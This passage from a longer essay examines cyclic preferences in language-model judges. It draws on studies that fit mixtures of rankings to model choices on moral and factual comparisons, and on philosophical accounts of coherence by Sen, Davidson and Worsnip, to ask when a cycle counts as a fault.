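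Overfitting can't explain the gains, because the pairs were hidden. The choices must have some structure that a single scale misses, but that structure need not consist of orderings, because the researchers compared the mixture only with single scales. A judge that weighs several criteria might also produce choices that a mixture predicts better than one scale does. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look like several orderings.

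### Recovering orderings from pairs

Pairwise choices may also fit more than one set of orderings. If a judge picks each of the patient's drafts half the time in every comparison, it might be alternating between the orderings A, B, C and C, B, A. It might just as well be alternating between B, C, A and A, C, B, or choosing at random.

When there are more items and the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, fewer mixtures of orderings can produce the same choice probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that choice probabilities determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models except in a negligible set of special cases. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this proof applies when there are at least five items and data on every pair, and many related questions remain open. Chawla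 and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and added guessing to their model.

They therefore checked their method on simulated choices. With one true ordering, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, the estimated and true scores still correlated at 0.95 in the example they show. Recovery failed when there were many similar orderings or when guessing dominated. These simulations all started from a real mixture, so they don't show how many orderings the method would report for a judge that had none.

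### Moral Machine victims and the size of Denver

On the Moral Machine, the fit produced a single ordering for Gemma 4 31B, which protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. It produced three orderings for the human choices. The most common, with 59 percent of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's (a rank correlation of 0.68). Another, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. The last, with 15 percent, was unrelated to Gemma 4's. The human choices came from many different people, so finding several orderings among them is unsurprising.

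Gemma 3 12B had two main orderings, but neither corresponds to a recognisable moral outlook. One favours sparing a pregnant woman and sacrificing a child in a pushchair. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Comparing overall rankings can also give a wrong impression of whether two models' separate orderings agree. Qwen 3.6 and GPT-OSS had similar overall rankings, although some of their separate orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS shared some orderings despite having dissimilar overall rankings.

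The factual tasks make it harder to read an inferred ordering as a set of values. City populations and half-lives each have one true order, yet the fit found several orderings for four of the seven models on each task. DeepSeek-R1's main ordering placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st, while two others with a combined weight of 41 percent placed it third. These orderings differ on a matter of fact, so they don't show that the model holds rival values. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items.

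They treat the orderings in moral tasks differently, as coherent but distinct systems of value. That may be right for some of them, but the fit can't establish it, because a persistent misreading of one pedestrian would be represented in the same way as a moral disagreement. The number of orderings by itself also doesn't show where they came from. To show that a model absorbed them from its training data, researchers would have to vary that data and see whether the orderings changed.

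### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested whether language models weigh moral values, which the researchers regard as part of moral competence. They used GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Given two violations, the model had to name the morally worse one. The violations covered seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each was described in one sentence, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

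The sentences came in six groups of seven, from the most severe violations to the least. Each model compared all 21 pairs within each group, in both orders of presentation. The researchers analysed the two orders separately, which gave 60 choice sets (5 models × 6 groups × 2 orders). They used the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first output token, so one query gave the whole choice probability without sampling answers.

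They applied three standards to each set. A single order fits if one ranking agrees with the more probable choice in every pair. That order is decisive if each of those choices has a probability of at least 0.9. A mixture fits if some collection of rankings, each drawn with a fixed probability, reproduces all 21 choice probabilities. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets met each standard.

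| Model | Single order | Decisive single order | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only 0.24 percent of the time, so 60 percent is far above chance. Some of that consistency came from position bias, however. In the fifth group, Gemini changed its choice in 20 of the 21 pairs when the sentences swapped places, so its two rankings were almost exact opposites. Both sets of choices still count as consistent, although position largely determined the rankings.

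Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the list of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases (87 percent). This measure is strict, since a single swap between neighbouring principles counts as a change. But in 8 of the 30 cases the reversal changed whether a single order fitted, and in 5 it changed whether a mixture did. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, with the same result in both presentation orders for three of its six groups.

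All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also fitted a single order. None of the 24 cyclic sets in this experiment fitted a mixture, which counts against the parliament view more than the 22 percent figure does.

The mixture standard is strict, though, and even a judge that almost always makes the same choices can fail it. Suppose P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.99 and P(A,C) is 0.97. P(C,A) is then 0.03, so P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) add up to 2.01, just over the limit of 2 for randomly drawn rankings. Llama 4's only decisive set failed the mixture standard, which can only happen through discrepancies of this general kind. The cyclic sets may have failed by much more, but the researchers report only whether each set passed.

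### Orderings created by averaging

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 choice probabilities for every pair of principles, as many studies do. The averages for four of the five models, all except Llama 4, fitted both a single order and a mixture of orders. All four models ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. Anyone who saw only the averages would think the models shared a stable and rather human set of moral priorities.

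Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched no single set's ranking. The researchers say the same of GPT-5.2, but their table shows that the model gave its averaged ranking in both orders of its fourth group.

If every set comes from a mixture of orderings, so does their average, because one can draw a set at random and then draw an ordering from its mixture. But the average can fit a mixture even when the individual sets do not. For example, the judge that always picks the first draft can produce a perfect cycle, which no mixture can, and then the opposite cycle when the drafts change places. The two cycles average to one half for every pair, which a mixture fits perfectly.

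With single orders, averaging can go wrong in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example that works for the patient's drafts:

| | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | A, B, C |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

If the two sets came from two wordings of the prompt, the judge would have a consistent ranking under each wording, and the cycle would exist only in the average.

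### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" to mean a single scale with independent noise, and they reject that model. Wasson and colleagues use "general random utility model" to mean a mixture of orderings, which is what Chawla and colleagues propose. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) use a clearer name for the mixture, "random preference model". They treat it and weak stochastic transitivity as two ways of describing variable choices.

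The studies also differ in how they test mixtures. The choice probabilities from any mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit would pass Wasson and colleagues' test, because each part of it is itself a mixture of orderings. A Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to drawing an ordering from noisy scores, and guessing is equivalent to drawing one of all possible orderings at random. But Chawla and colleagues asked whether the best mixture predicts the evaluator's choices better than a single scale, which it can do without matching the evaluator's choice probabilities exactly. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture matches them exactly.

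The data differ as well:

| Study | How it measured choices | Data behind the mixture result | Items per set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | Sampled answers | Four wordings and both orders, pooled | 50 | Usually predicts as well as or better than one scale |
| Wasson and colleagues | First-token probabilities | One wording and one order at a time | 7 | Fits 22% of sets |

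Pooling is probably the most important difference. Chawla and colleagues separated the wordings and orders when they tested for a single scale, but pooled them all before fitting the mixture. In the joke task, two of the four wordings told the model that it was a professional comedian. If the model had one sense of humour as a comedian and another without the role, the pooled counts would contain two orderings, even though the prompt, rather than a random draw, determined which one the model used. This dependence on the prompt would still matter to people who phrase their questions differently, but it wouldn't explain cycles under a single prompt.

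*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026), a study of gambles that shares some researchers with the moral study, supports this suspicion. It also used first-token probabilities, but averaged the two orders of presentation. On average across 20 models and sets of five gambles, a mixture fitted 25 to 28 of the 30 conditions, depending on the temperature setting. So first-token probabilities don't by themselves make mixtures fail. The fit improved as the temperature rose, which the researchers attribute to probabilities moving towards one half, where a mixture fits trivially.

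The number of items matters too, since each additional item adds conditions that a mixture must meet. Two thirds of all possible combinations of choice probabilities fit some mixture when there are three items, but 5 percent do when there are five, as Song and colleagues noted in their earlier study of Llama models. A test with seven moral principles is therefore harder to pass than one with five gambles.

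First-token probabilities may still differ from answers given after reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models on 100 moral scenarios, with and without reasoning. Overall agreement between the models barely changed. But on 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. So first-token probabilities may be least informative about close cases, where cycles are also most likely.

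Sampled reasoning could also select an ordering, if the reasoning happens to start with symptoms in one run and with pharmacology in another. Several of Chawla and colleagues' models reason before answering, but Qwen 2.5, which doesn't, had about as many orderings as those that do.

### A test that could decide

Neither study can show that one ordering determines more than one verdict. If a judge draws a new ordering for every comparison, it has the same choice probabilities as a judge that picks accuracy, clarity or safety advice at random as its criterion each time. The parliament view therefore makes a different prediction from the several-criteria explanation only if one ordering can determine several verdicts.

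A developer could test this by asking the judge, before it sees any drafts, to write down what matters in an answer to the patient's question. She would then attach that statement to three separate prompts, one for each pair of drafts. She would repeat the process with many new statements, keeping the wording and order of presentation fixed.

Suppose the statements express the pharmacist's, layperson's and nurse's priorities equally often, and the judge follows them without error. Verdicts would form a cycle a third of the time when based on three separate statements, but never when they share one. One verdict would also help predict another based on the same statement. Only the layperson ranks B above A, and she also ranks B above C, so a statement that leads to B over A should always lead to B over C, a verdict that occurs only two thirds of the time overall. If cycles were just as common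 with a shared statement, the orderings would not explain them, at least not through anything the judge had written down.

Putting all three comparisons in one conversation would be simpler, but the judge could then see its earlier verdicts and adjust the later ones to match. Seeing them might not make it more consistent, however. When Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober showed 12 models their ten most recent choices, the average number of conditions that fitted a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7 out of 30, and the average number that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1.

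Chawla and colleagues could run an easier check on the data they already have by applying the two-thirds bound to every trio of items, separately for each wording and order. If the sums were often clearly above 2, that would refute the mixture for those prompts.

### Transitivity of each ordering

If the mixture view is right, each ordering must be transitive, but their combination need not be. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same model to human choices. On this model, a person's preferences are transitive at any given moment but can change over time.

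Weak stochastic transitivity is then the wrong requirement, though it is the natural one for a judge that has one ranking and makes random errors. A judge with P(A,B) and P(B,C) of 0.6 and P(A,C) of 0.4 violates it, but could be drawing from consistent orderings. Conversely, a judge that always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time, satisfies it and can't be drawing from consistent orderings. Every ordering with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so P(A,C) would have to be 1.

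The mixture Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score in every ordering, so the orderings it infers are transitive no matter how the judge behaved. Evidence that a judge meets the requirement therefore has to come from how well the mixture fits, or from verdicts that share a draw.

A developer who accepts the mixture view has a reason to use one ordering for the whole choice. Suppose every ordering in the judge places A above A−, the version without the warning signs. If the judge ranks all the drafts by a single ordering, A− cannot come first. In a knockout where an ordering is drawn anew for each match, A− can still win, because A can lose a match under one ordering and A− can win the final under another.

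The answer the patient gets would still depend on which ordering the judge drew, and transitivity doesn't determine which one it should use. Each of DeepSeek-R1's orderings of the cities is transitive, but they can't all be right about Denver, and a census can show which is most accurate. For the three drafts, somebody has to decide how much the pharmacology, the plain language and the list of symptoms matter to this patient.

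## Incoherent judgement and the attribution of values

The cycle is a normative inconsistency in the judge itself only if the judge holds, by a single standard, that draft A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. To establish this, the developer has to rule out that the judge made a mistake, is reporting other people's votes, or is switching between criteria or orderings.

### Four conditions

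A cycle of three verdicts is incoherent judgement only if the same evaluator gives all three, comparing the same responses and answering the same question by the same standard each time. The verdicts must also stay the same when the comparisons are repeated or the responses are shown in a different order. Any of these conditions can fail in ordinary use, and the cycle then has a different explanation.

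Suppose the developer installs a new version of the judge after two comparisons. The old version ranks the drafts A, B, C from best to worst, so it picks A over B and B over C. The new version ranks them C, A, B, so it picks C over A. The log contains a cycle, but this shows only that the two versions disagree.

The responses can change without anybody noticing. For example, the software might shorten the longer draft whenever two drafts exceed the space in the prompt. Draft A fits beside B, but loses its last paragraph, including the warning signs, when it is paired with C. The judge has then picked C over a shortened A, and could still rank the full version of A first.

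The question can also change. Before the third comparison, the patient might mention feeling dizzy, and the software might add this to the prompt. C's list of symptoms would then matter more than it did before. All three verdicts may be right, because the third answers a different question.

If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, but picks C over A only when C comes first, the cycle comes from position bias. Rewording the prompt also tests whether the judge's preferences are stable. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models three moral dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

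They measure instability by how much the rate at which the judge picks an option varies between wordings, minus the variation that chance would produce. Suppose the judge compares C with A 100 times in each of five wordings, and picks C 90 times in four of them but only 10 times in the fifth. The variance between wordings is 0.128, of which chance explains about 0.002. The verdict depends on the wording, even though the average rate of 74 percent looks like a fairly firm preference for C.

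Libert and colleagues also state that cyclic preferences unambiguously indicate an incoherent policy. They define a policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts, and call it coherent if its verdicts stay the same when irrelevant features of a situation change and respond when relevant ones do. But a policy with cyclic preferences can meet this definition. For example, an evaluator that reports the majority view of the pharmacist, the layperson and the nurse could keep its verdicts through any rewording and change them whenever the majorities changed. Elsewhere the researchers are more cautious. They require verdicts to shift steadily only along a single dimension, such as the size of the leak, because people dispute the right way to trade one value against another, as the patient's cycle requires.

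A judge that cycles because it always prefers the draft that wins on more criteria also meets all four conditions. If "C is better than A" means only that C wins on more criteria, all three verdicts are true. If it means that C would be the better answer for the patient, the verdicts are incoherent, since they can't all be true given that "better than" is transitive. The outputs alone don't show which reading is right.

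### The last apple in the basket

The economist Amartya Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that this problem affects all choices. Nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses two of Amartya Sen's examples. In one, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a basket, but takes an apple when the basket holds two. This breaks a standard consistency rule, that someone who chooses an option from a larger menu should also choose it from a smaller menu that includes it. Her choices aren't a cycle, but they look just as contradictory, since she seems to prefer nothing to an apple and then an apple to nothing. She likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one.

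In the other example, somebody accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but would stay at home if the host also offered cocaine, because they would learn something about the host from the extra option.

Bossert and Suzumura reply that the usual theory of rational choice can accommodate norms like the guest's. Their method has three steps:

1. For each menu, list the options that the norm forbids.
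2. Remove those options.
3. Check whether a single preference relation explains the choices from what remains.

When there is only one apple, the guest's norm rules out taking it, so her taking nothing is not evidence about her tastes. A preference for apples over nothing then explains both choices.

This reply concedes Sen's main point, since nobody can apply the method without knowing the norm. The method also accepts any list of forbidden options, although Bossert and Suzumura don't suggest that every such list is reasonable. A norm that forbade picking B over A, C over B, and A over C would excuse the patient's judge completely. Inventing norms after the fact can therefore remove any cycle, just as relabelling the drafts did.

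So we need independent evidence before attributing a norm. We could ask the guest about her manners, and the developer can read the instructions she gave the judge. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen grants that we still have practical reasons to use conditions of internal consistency. A developer can likewise treat a cycle as a warning sign, as long as she checks the instructions before calling it a fault.

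### What the developer asked for

The same cycle can be a fault under one instruction and a correct answer under another.

| Question in the prompt | When a cycle is a fault |
|---|---|
| Which answer would be better for this patient? | Whenever the four conditions hold, because at least one verdict is false |
| Which answer would most of our raters prefer? | Only if it misreports the raters |
| Which answer wins on more of these criteria? | Only if the judge has scored or counted wrongly |
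| Which answer better exposes the other's mistakes? | Only if a verdict is wrong about its own pair, since A may expose B's mistakes, B expose C's, and C expose A's |

If the developer asks which answer would be better for the patient and the judge merely counts criteria, the judge is using an unreliable method, even if the count happens to produce a ranking.

A prompt to "choose the better response" doesn't define "better", but the purpose of the comparison can. Here the patient will read one draft and act on it, so the better draft is the one that would serve her best. If the four conditions hold, the judge's cyclic preferences are a fault.

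### Whether there is a preference to criticise

In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which mostly collects papers from the 1960s and 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson doubts that anybody could clearly have cyclic preferences. He had helped devise the money-pump example of 1955 and spent several years running experiments on choice.

In one experiment, people chose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeated this in later sessions. They got no feedback, and the options were complicated enough that they couldn't remember their earlier choices. Cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everybody was close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson combined each person's choices from all the sessions and took the more frequent choice in each pair as the real preference, almost no cycles remained.

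He concluded that choices are easy to interpret as consistent. An interpreter can dismiss an odd choice as a slip, or suppose that the person saw B offered with A as a different option from B offered with C.

Davidson's main argument is that we can make sense of attributing a preference to someone only against a background of coherent attitudes, just as we can measure length only because "longer than" is transitive. If three rods each seemed longer than the next in a circle, we would suspect our measurements before we gave up transitivity. Likewise, a preference cycle is evidence that we have misidentified someone's preferences before it is evidence that those preferences are irrational.

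On this view, a cycle that meets all four conditions may show that the judge has no preferences among the drafts, which would leave nothing to criticise. But Davidson requires a large degree of consistency, not perfection, and he thinks we can make sense of errors once we have found enough agreement. The verdict therefore depends on how consistent the judge's other comparisons are. Suppose a judge compares eight drafts in pairs, which gives 56 triples. If only one triple is cyclic, the judge has a ranking and the cycle is a departure from it, but if 14 are cyclic, the average when each comparison is decided by a coin toss, the judge may have no preferences among the drafts.

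Davidson's evidence from people doesn't carry over to language models. A judge that sees each pair in a new prompt can't become more consistent with practice. In Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober's study of gambles, seeing recent choices made the models less consistent.

### Coherence as a requirement in its own right

Even if the judge has cyclic preferences, the incoherence may be only a sign of some other fault. Philosophers often distinguish substantive from structural rationality, as Way (2022) explains in a review of Alex Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together*. People are substantively rational when they respond correctly to reasons, for example by believing what their evidence supports, and structurally rational when their attitudes fit together.

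In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Kolodny argues against the Myth of Formal Coherence, the idea that there are requirements simply to have coherent beliefs and intentions. On his view, there are only reasons for and against particular attitudes, and people who follow those reasons generally end up coherent. If we extend this to the patient's judge, the fault lies in whichever verdict the drafts don't support, and the cycle shows only that there is such a verdict. This would explain why reversing an arbitrarily chosen verdict is no improvement.

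In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip asks what incoherence is and leaves open whether we have reason to avoid it. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone who holds them all and is fully aware of doing so is disposed to give one up. One of his cases is a philosopher planning a Saturday. Considering two options at a time, he would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, volunteer than watch television, and watch television than work on the article. These preferences are easiest to keep if he never considers all three options together.

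A judge that compares each pair in a separate prompt is always unaware of its other verdicts. A developer could show the judge its three verdicts, without mentioning that they form a cycle, and ask whether it stands by each of them. But a language model may change a verdict just because somebody questions it, so the developer would also need to ask about three verdicts that form a ranking. If the judge revised those just as often, the questioning would be causing the revisions, rather than the cycle.

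Kiesewetter's *Review of Fitting Things Together* credits Worsnip's account with explaining both why we feel pressure to reinterpret people who seem incoherent and why real incoherence is still possible. The account thus keeps much of what Davidson said about preferences without making cyclic preferences unintelligible.

Kiesewetter is less convinced by the book's further claim that incoherence itself gives us a reason to treat a combination of attitudes as off-limits when we deliberate. He compares this to saying that we have a reason to follow the rules of grammar even when nothing else, such as being understood, depends on our doing so. He sees no better support for one claim than for the other.

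The two philosophers also disagree about cycles in which each preference is permissible on its own, for example because the options are incommensurable. Worsnip considers such a cycle irrational, even though the person has responded correctly to every reason. Kiesewetter points out that preferences usually go along with judgements that one option is better, and argues that reasons can't support every judgement in a cycle of these judgements. If a cycle of preferences involves no such judgements, he is willing to give up the intuition that it is irrational.

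For an AI judge, this disagreement matters mainly when the prompt forces a choice. If the judge believes that draft A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, both philosophers would find fault. If it considers none of the drafts better than another and prefers one in each pair only because it has to name a winner, Worsnip would still call the preferences incoherent, while Kiesewetter might not. If the picks are arbitrary and express no preference, neither philosopher would object.

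### From a cycle to no moral weighing

Wasson and colleagues use transitivity to challenge a claim about what AI systems value. They imagine a language model choosing between military targets. It judges attacking target A worse than attacking B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy an important religious site. The model may justify each judgement well, but it can't have been choosing by how wrong each attack is. The argument runs:

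1. To weigh moral values is, at least in part, to treat some violations as worse than others.
2. If a model does this, some ranking of the violations represents its choices.
3. A ranking can represent the choices only if they are transitive.
4. The model's choices are not transitive.
5. So nobody is justified in saying that the model weighs moral values, whatever its written explanations say.

Wasson and colleagues don't argue that transitive judgements imply this kind of moral weighing. Transitivity is necessary for it but not sufficient, because a process with no moral content could also produce a ranking.

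The conclusion goes too far when a cycle is local. If a model's choices between seven violations follow a ranking except that it reverses the third and the fifth, there is one cycle among the 35 trios, and 20 of the 21 choices fit the ranking. A test that requires every trio to be transitive fails both this model and one that chooses by tossing coins. The conclusion is much more plausible for Llama 4, whose averaged choices violated transitivity in 11 of the 35 trios, compared with an average of about 9 for coin tosses.

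Cyclic preferences in people raise a similar difficulty. Some of Tversky's students produced stable cycles when choosing between gambles, yet they evidently considered both payoffs and probabilities. Wasson and colleagues could reply that we have plenty of other evidence about people, whereas a model's written explanations may imitate reasoning that played no part in its choices. That is fair, but their argument would then depend mostly on the lack of other evidence, which we would also lack for a perfectly transitive model.

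Line 2 is the weakest premise. Wasson and colleagues describe the relevant ability as weighing the values at stake "in the current decision". A model can do that in every decision without using the same weights in all of them. The judge that took the square root of each difference between drafts responded to the size of every advantage on every criterion, and it still produced a cycle. Line 2 therefore needs the added claim that weighing requires a single scale for all decisions. It is reasonable to demand a single scale from a system whose choices have to fit together, but the meaning of weighing does not require one.

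The effects of presentation order are better evidence than the cycles that the models aren't weighing moral considerations. Grok ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven violations in one presentation order, but sixth when the sentences in each pair were swapped. No moral consideration had changed, yet both sets of choices were transitive, so Grok passed the test both times. People's moral judgements also shift with order, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effect is larger in language models. They also didn't check that the models classified each sentence as a violation of the intended principle, so the rankings may not reflect those principles at all.

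### Evidence of moral competence

This argument relies on a distinction between moral performance and moral competence from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

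*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that the group identified in testing for competence. The first is that a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the problem. A transitive ranking does not rule this out, because the model could have copied it.

Moral judgement also depends on many interacting considerations, which a competent model has to separate from irrelevant ones. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend varying both relevant and irrelevant features, along with the question's wording and format. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply.

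The last difficulty is pluralism. Models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, and Haas and colleagues think that a model with many users should accommodate more than one set of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of orderings makes this requirement measurable. But a model that drew an ordering at random for each patient would fit a mixture without accommodating anyone's values. A model that adapted to each patient's values might use a single ordering for each patient, and would show a mixture only when a researcher pooled results across patients.

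A developer can run the recommended kind of test on a judge with cyclic preferences. She deletes the list of symptoms from draft C and asks the judge to compare it with A again. Then she restores the list and changes an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week in the greeting. If deleting the list reverses the verdict and changing the day doesn't, the judge is responding to something that matters to the patient. It is still wrong about at least one pair, but the developer now knows that it can recognise a relevant consideration and has trouble combining it with the others.
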